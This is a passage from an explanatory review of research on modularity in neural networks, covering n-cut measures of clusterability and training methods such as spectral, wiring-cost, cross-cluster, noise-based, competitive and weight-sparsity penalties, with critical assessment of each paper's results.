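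Bushnaq and colleagues also group subcomponents into larger components, based on which ones tend to be important on the same tokens rather than on the strength of their arcs. These groups can cross blocks. One that responds to opening angle brackets has pieces in the attention layers of the second and third blocks. The method misses mechanisms whose parts act on different tokens, and the researchers say they did not tune it carefully. Two subcomponents can also be important at the same time without exchanging anything, like the duck and shadow counts, so these groups need not have dense arcs inside and few between them. One could test whether they do by averaging the arcs over many prompts and computing an n-cut.

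Reconstruction error affects this method differently. A remainder term makes the pieces add up exactly to the original weights. Without the remainder, the full set of subcomponents still predicts text as well as the original model did after 82% of its training. But a graph shows only the subcomponents that an input needs, and with the others switched off, the model predicts text as well as the original did after 8% to 12% of its training. An n-cut of the smaller graph would describe that weaker model and leave out any connections that account for the difference in performance.

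Requiring the graph to survive every possible ablation would be too strict. In a network with superposition, many inactive mechanisms each add a little noise, and these contributions normally cancel. Removing only the negative ones could change the output drastically, even though none of the mechanisms matters much by itself. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore don't want complete robustness, but they have no settled rule for how much to require. The choice determines how many nodes and arcs remain in the graph, so it would also affect the n-cut.

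## Training a network to have few cross-connections

If ordinary training leaves half or more of a group's arc strength crossing its border, researchers can change the training instead. They usually do this by adding a penalty to the error that training reduces:

total loss = prediction error + λ × penalty

A larger λ makes the penalty smaller but lowers accuracy. The methods differ mainly in what they penalise, which also determines whether a network with a low penalty can still be hard to study in parts.

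### Penalising the score

N-cut is awkward to use as a penalty because it depends on a partition, and training can't move a neuron gradually from one group to another. Filan and colleagues therefore penalise the eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, which change smoothly with the weights. The Cheeger inequality guarantees that a network with a small second eigenvalue has a fairly good division into two groups, and similar results hold for more groups. Lowering an eigenvalue strengthens connections between neurons with similar values in its eigenvector and weakens connections between neurons with very different values.

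The researchers tested this on digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, using networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons and about 12,000 weights. Larger networks seemed to need too much computation, mostly because of a coding problem that they noticed only when the paper was ready. They penalised the second, third and fourth eigenvalues, scored the results with twelve groups, and averaged each row over ten networks.

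| Penalty | Pruning | n-cut | n-cut of copies | Passed | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10.020 | 10.035 | 2 of 10 | 0.957 |
| no | yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 0.934 |
| yes | no | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 0.959 |
| yes | yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 0.896 |

With pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, so the share of connection strength leaving a group fell from 59% to 46%. Test accuracy fell from 0.934 to 0.896, which means the network makes over 50% more mistakes, though Filan and colleagues call the loss small.

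Without pruning, the penalty did not reduce accuracy, but the regularised networks had a worse average n-cut than their shuffled copies. The paper says that regularised networks are more clusterable in both absolute and relative terms, but this result contradicts the relative claim. The penalty may have lowered the n-cut partly by making the weights more unequal, which makes almost any arrangement of them easier to divide.

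The other method changes only the starting weights and leaves training as usual. It gives each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random, then multiplies the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. About one pair in ten shares a tag, so the average strength stays the same.

This worked better than the penalty. In the larger digit networks from the main experiments, the n-cut after pruning was 5.75, compared with 8.88 from an ordinary start and 9.20 for the copies. Accuracy was 98.3%, compared with 98.4% from an ordinary start. The clothing networks improved almost as much, and all twenty networks passed the shuffle test.

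So networks with very different n-cuts can be equally accurate, and the starting weights strongly influence which one training produces. But the tags were random, so groups based on them that survive training needn't correspond to natural parts of the task. Filan and colleagues didn't test whether the groups had distinct functions.

The method hardly worked on convolutional networks. None of the ten small networks passed after pruning, and none of the ten VGG networks passed with or without pruning. These networks started with gentler factors, 0.8 and 2.8, which may be part of the reason.

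### Penalising long connections

A penalty on length doesn't require anyone to choose groups. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave every neuron a position, with each layer spread out along a line, and called their method Brain-Inspired Modular Training. Its penalty is

wiring cost = sum over all connections of (absolute weight × length)

plus a smaller charge for biases. Length is the sideways distance plus the distance between layers. In their experiments on formulas, a connection across the full width of the network cost about twenty times as much as an equally strong one running straight ahead. Neurons that exchange strong signals therefore cost less when they are close together.

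Gradual changes to the weights can leave a strong connection stuck where its penalty is high. So every 200 steps, the program tries swapping important neurons with others in the same layer, along with their weights, and keeps the swaps that reduce the penalty. Swapping neurons within the hidden layers changes their positions but not what the network computes.

One network learned two formulas that used different pairs of inputs, and it split into two parallel parts. Another learned to compute the distance between two points. In one of its layers, only one neuron remained active, and its activity closely followed the squared distance, the natural intermediate result. Pictures of these networks show how the task divides, at least when the researchers already know what to expect.

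All the networks were small enough to train on one ordinary processor in at most two hours. The largest model type was a two-block transformer with a stream of width 32. Accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0% on digits and stayed at 100% on two algebra tasks. Errors on the three formula tasks were small but rose by factors of about 1.3, 8 and 11.

Liu and colleagues judge the result mainly from drawings in which thicker lines represent stronger weights. They point out that the drawings include every weight and look sparse because many lines are too thin to see. Measuring the n-cut would have shown the combined strength of those faint connections.

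Even clearly visible modules can depend on one another to produce the right answer. A network that added two numbers and took the remainder after dividing by 59 formed three branches. Removing one branch cut accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the branch. The branches seem to produce partial answers that the network has to add together. Liu and colleagues instead compare them to voters in a majority vote, but three reliable voters could lose one and still reach the right answer. An analyst could still study each branch separately, but would have to combine them to explain the network's accuracy.

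### Penalising arcs between preset groups

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, choose the groups first and penalise the weights between them. They usually divide the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into four equal blocks, simply in the order in which the neurons are stored. They then measure

C = squared weights inside the groups ÷ all squared weights

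and train the network to reduce prediction error − λ × C. Choosing the groups by clustering gave a slightly better start, but the advantage disappeared during training.

They applied this to small image networks and a one-block transformer that learned modular addition. They also applied it while fine-tuning GPT-2 small and Pythia-70m on Wikipedia text, and a one-billion-parameter Gemma model on chemistry questions. In Pythia-70m, C for four groups rose from 0.24 before fine-tuning, about what random groups would give, to 0.97 after two passes through the fine-tuning data.

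Because C squares the weights, weak weights count for very little, and a network with a C of 0.97 can still have substantial connections between groups. Suppose a network has four groups, with all the weights inside groups one size and all those between groups another. At a C of 0.97, the weights between groups would be about 11% as strong as those inside but three times as numerous, so they would carry about a quarter of the total arc strength.

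Golechha and colleagues conclude that overall performance didn't drop, although they also report that the modular Gemma model did worse than the ordinary one. The penalty may have only a small effect on accuracy in image networks. When other researchers retested it on photographs from 100 classes, accuracy was 57.7% with the penalty and 58.8% without it.

The researchers looked for specialisation by switching off either one group or all but one. On CIFAR-10, groups specialised in classes with or without the penalty. In Gemma, hardly any groups specialised in kinds of chemistry question under either form of training. The GPT-2 results are difficult to interpret because the main text and the appendix contradict each other about which model has more groups that can predict a token on their own.

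The penalty's one clear benefit was smaller circuits. Golechha and colleagues used a pruning program to find the smallest part of a CIFAR-10 network that could still recognise each class. Without the penalty, these circuits had 61% more parameters on average. By their count, the penalty applied to only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 connections, so deleting those connections can't explain the difference. Four equal groups in a 64-by-64 matrix would have 3,072 connections between them, but that is still only about 1% of the total. A smaller circuit should be easier to study, but they didn't test whether anyone understood these circuits better.

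### Meeting the penalty without separating the computation

Training can satisfy a penalty on one matrix by moving the mixing into other matrices. For example, the doubling network from the previous section has hidden neurons that hold a − b and a + b, and its outputs are 2a and 2b. If we add a second hidden layer that copies the first, each neuron in the first layer connects only to its copy in the second. If we treat each neuron and its copy as a group, C has a perfect score of 1 for the matrix between the two hidden layers. But both outputs still depend on both groups, so disabling either group makes both outputs wrong.

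The copying matrix also weakens Golechha and colleagues' theoretical argument that a modular matrix leaves exponentially fewer directions in which to represent features. That would be true if every feature had to stay within one group. But the copying matrix is perfectly modular and passes on every combination of its inputs, including features spread across both groups.

Penalising the absolute weights in every matrix closes this gap in the doubling network. The original mixed version has eight weights of size 1, which total 8, while the version with separate chains has four weights of size 1.41, which total 5.66. The penalty is therefore lower for the separate chains. A penalty on squared weights is 8 for both versions, so it favours neither.

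Golechha and colleagues suggest extending their method to several layers by matching the output groups of one matrix to the input groups of the next. In a transformer, the matching would also have to include attention and every block that reads from the residual stream, because attention can still mix information from different groups if only the feedforward matrices are penalised. This may be why they did not find more specialisation, but the groups may instead have been the wrong size, or they may have tested for the wrong jobs.

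Filan and colleagues standardise the weights to rule out rescaling, but this doesn't reveal whether strong signals cancel, because the weights alone don't show how active the neurons are.

### Penalising activity as well as weights

In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) first added noise to neurons, which led them to a penalty that takes activity into account. Each of their networks had three hidden layers of 32 neurons and about 2,300 weights. It received four unrelated numbers and had to apply a different curved function to each. A network could do this with four separate tracks, but ordinary training mixed the inputs.

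Adding equally large noise to every neuron didn't help. When the noise grew with a neuron's activity, the neurons formed four groups, one for each input. Noise reaches the next layer through a neuron's outgoing weights, so the extra error it causes there is

extra error = noise strength² × sum of (outgoing weight² × activity^α)

If α is 0, every neuron gets the same noise and the formula is just a penalty on squared weights, which, as in the doubling network, does not favor separate tracks. If α is 1 or 2, the penalty is largest for active neurons with strong outgoing weights. Qian and colleagues used this expression as a penalty, without adding noise, and obtained similar groups.

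When α is 2, the penalty works only with nonlinear neurons. In the doubling network with a = 3 and b = 5, for example, the expression equals 136 whether the hidden layer is mixed or separated. Qian and colleagues likewise found no modules when they trained a linear network with this kind of noise. In nonlinear networks, the effect was strong with a version of ReLU and weaker with S-shaped functions that level off. When α was 1, even a linear network with one hidden layer formed modules, but only when each example had a single non-zero input.

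Noise also reveals when a mixed network relies on terms that cancel. Its first output may contain terms from the other three inputs that add up to zero, which leaves the answer correct. Noise changes each term differently, so the total is no longer zero. With enough training data, networks trained with the new penalty withstood noise better than those trained with a penalty on squared weights, and the improvement appeared as their connections became modular.

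Dropout has a similar effect, because switching off a more active neuron removes more signal. Qian and colleagues found that switching off 5% of neurons at random also produced modules. This may help explain why dropout lowered the n-cut in Filan and colleagues' networks, in addition to the near-copies that Lange and colleagues described.

Stronger noise produced clearer groups but larger errors on new data. The penalty adds no noise during training, but it needs many more examples as the number of independent inputs grows. To learn that an output does not depend on an input, a network needs examples in which that input changes while the others stay nearly the same. If each input multiplied the number of examples needed by ten, four inputs would need around 10,000 examples and eight would need around 100 million, ignoring smaller factors.

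The groups matched the structure of the task, including where its parts had to interact. Mixing appeared in the first layer when two inputs had to be combined before the network applied the four functions, and in the last layer when the mixing had to come afterwards. This is better evidence of an understandable structure than a low score alone, but Qian and colleagues already knew the task's structure and did not test whether a person could use the method to discover the parts of an unfamiliar task.

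### Making groups compete

Béna and Goodman found that groups of neurons with few links between them do not necessarily specialise. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) control how the groups are used rather than limiting the weights between them. They divide a hidden layer of 512 neurons into four groups and, for each image, keep only the group with the strongest response and set the output of the other three to zero.

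One part of the penalty encourages a clear winner among the groups for each image. Another encourages all four groups to win equally often, because otherwise one group could win every image and leave the others unused. Neither part uses the image's label. The groups can change width during training, but their total width is fixed, so one can grow only if another shrinks.

The main network had about 1.6 million weights in its fully connected layers and learned 100 classes of photographs. Its accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 58.8% after ordinary training. Knowing which group won gave 0.94 bits of information about an image's class, out of a possible 2 bits. The strongest group gave 0.05 bits in an ordinary network and 0.07 bits in one trained with the penalty from Golechha and colleagues. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a group about three times as often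 as expected by chance.

Switching groups off gives less impressive results. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the group that won most often for it, then disabled that group. In the middle fully connected layer of the network trained with competition, accuracy fell by 11.0 percentage points more on the group's own classes than on others. The difference was 10.6 points in the ordinary network and 21.9 with the penalty of Golechha and colleagues, although the groups in that last network divided the classes very unevenly. In the next layer, competition gave the largest difference, 18.2 points, against 6.8 for ordinary training. The groups clearly respond to different classes, but the evidence that they do separate jobs depends on the layer.

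This training creates functional modules whose borders the researchers chose, much as in a mixture-of-experts model. It leaves the weights unconstrained, so the groups are not necessarily structural modules too. Rossigneux and Haroun mostly applied it to one layer and say they have not shown complete chains of modules across a network.

### Making every connection scarce

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made connections scarce throughout the network instead of dividing it into groups. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually tightened the limit until only about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then use only a few numbers in the residual stream, which discourages the network from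 spreading one concept over many places.

They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could still perform the task when every other node was held at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

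The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One early neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes the two kinds. An attention head later finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the place where the string ends. This account explains how the parts produce the answer, while a list of groups and the classes each is most associated with does not.

Gao and colleagues also used their account of a circuit to predict a mistake. To decide whether a list is nested, the model averages a signal from opening brackets over all the earlier text. They expected a longer list to dilute this signal and make the model choose the wrong ending, and it did, even when they ran the whole model. This successful prediction is the strongest evidence from any of these methods that the resulting network is easier to understand.

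The evidence so far covers only a few simple behaviours. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about a day on each. They kept the unused nodes at their average activity, which may be an easy test. In the princess example, Bushnaq and colleagues found that a six-part circuit passed one test but failed when the other parts became partly active.

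The circuits in a weight-sparse network are not necessarily natural modules. The four main components for closing strings have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses only nine of them. An analyst can follow 41 connections one at a time, so the circuit can be understandable without being isolated. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. It also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

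This method has much larger drawbacks than the others. At a fixed total size, removing more weights makes the model worse at predicting code. Making the model larger improves the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the model interpretable. They describe these models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think the models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

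### What the results say about ordinary networks

A successful penalty shows that a modular network can do the task, but not that ordinary training finds one, and several of these experiments suggest it doesn't. Qian and colleagues trained ordinary networks on a task with four independent parts and got connections that mixed the parts. Filan and colleagues had to change the starting weights to get a much lower n-cut at the same accuracy.

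A network trained to have few cross-connections may use the same method of computation as an ordinary network, even when its layout differs. Golechha and colleagues trained a transformer to do modular addition with completely separate groups in every component. The pattern in its embeddings closely resembled the one other researchers had found in an ordinary transformer, so both probably use the same trigonometric method. An analyst might therefore work out a method in a modular network and then look for it in an ordinary one.

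Gao and colleagues found that long lists also misled dense models of similar ability. This makes it more likely that those models average over brackets too, but other mechanisms could fail in the same way. To compare the two kinds of model more closely, they trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned translators between the two at each attention and feedforward layer. Training pushes predictions to stay close to the dense model's even when the computation switches from one model to the other partway through. If this works well, an analyst can change something in the sparse model and check the effect in the dense one. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.
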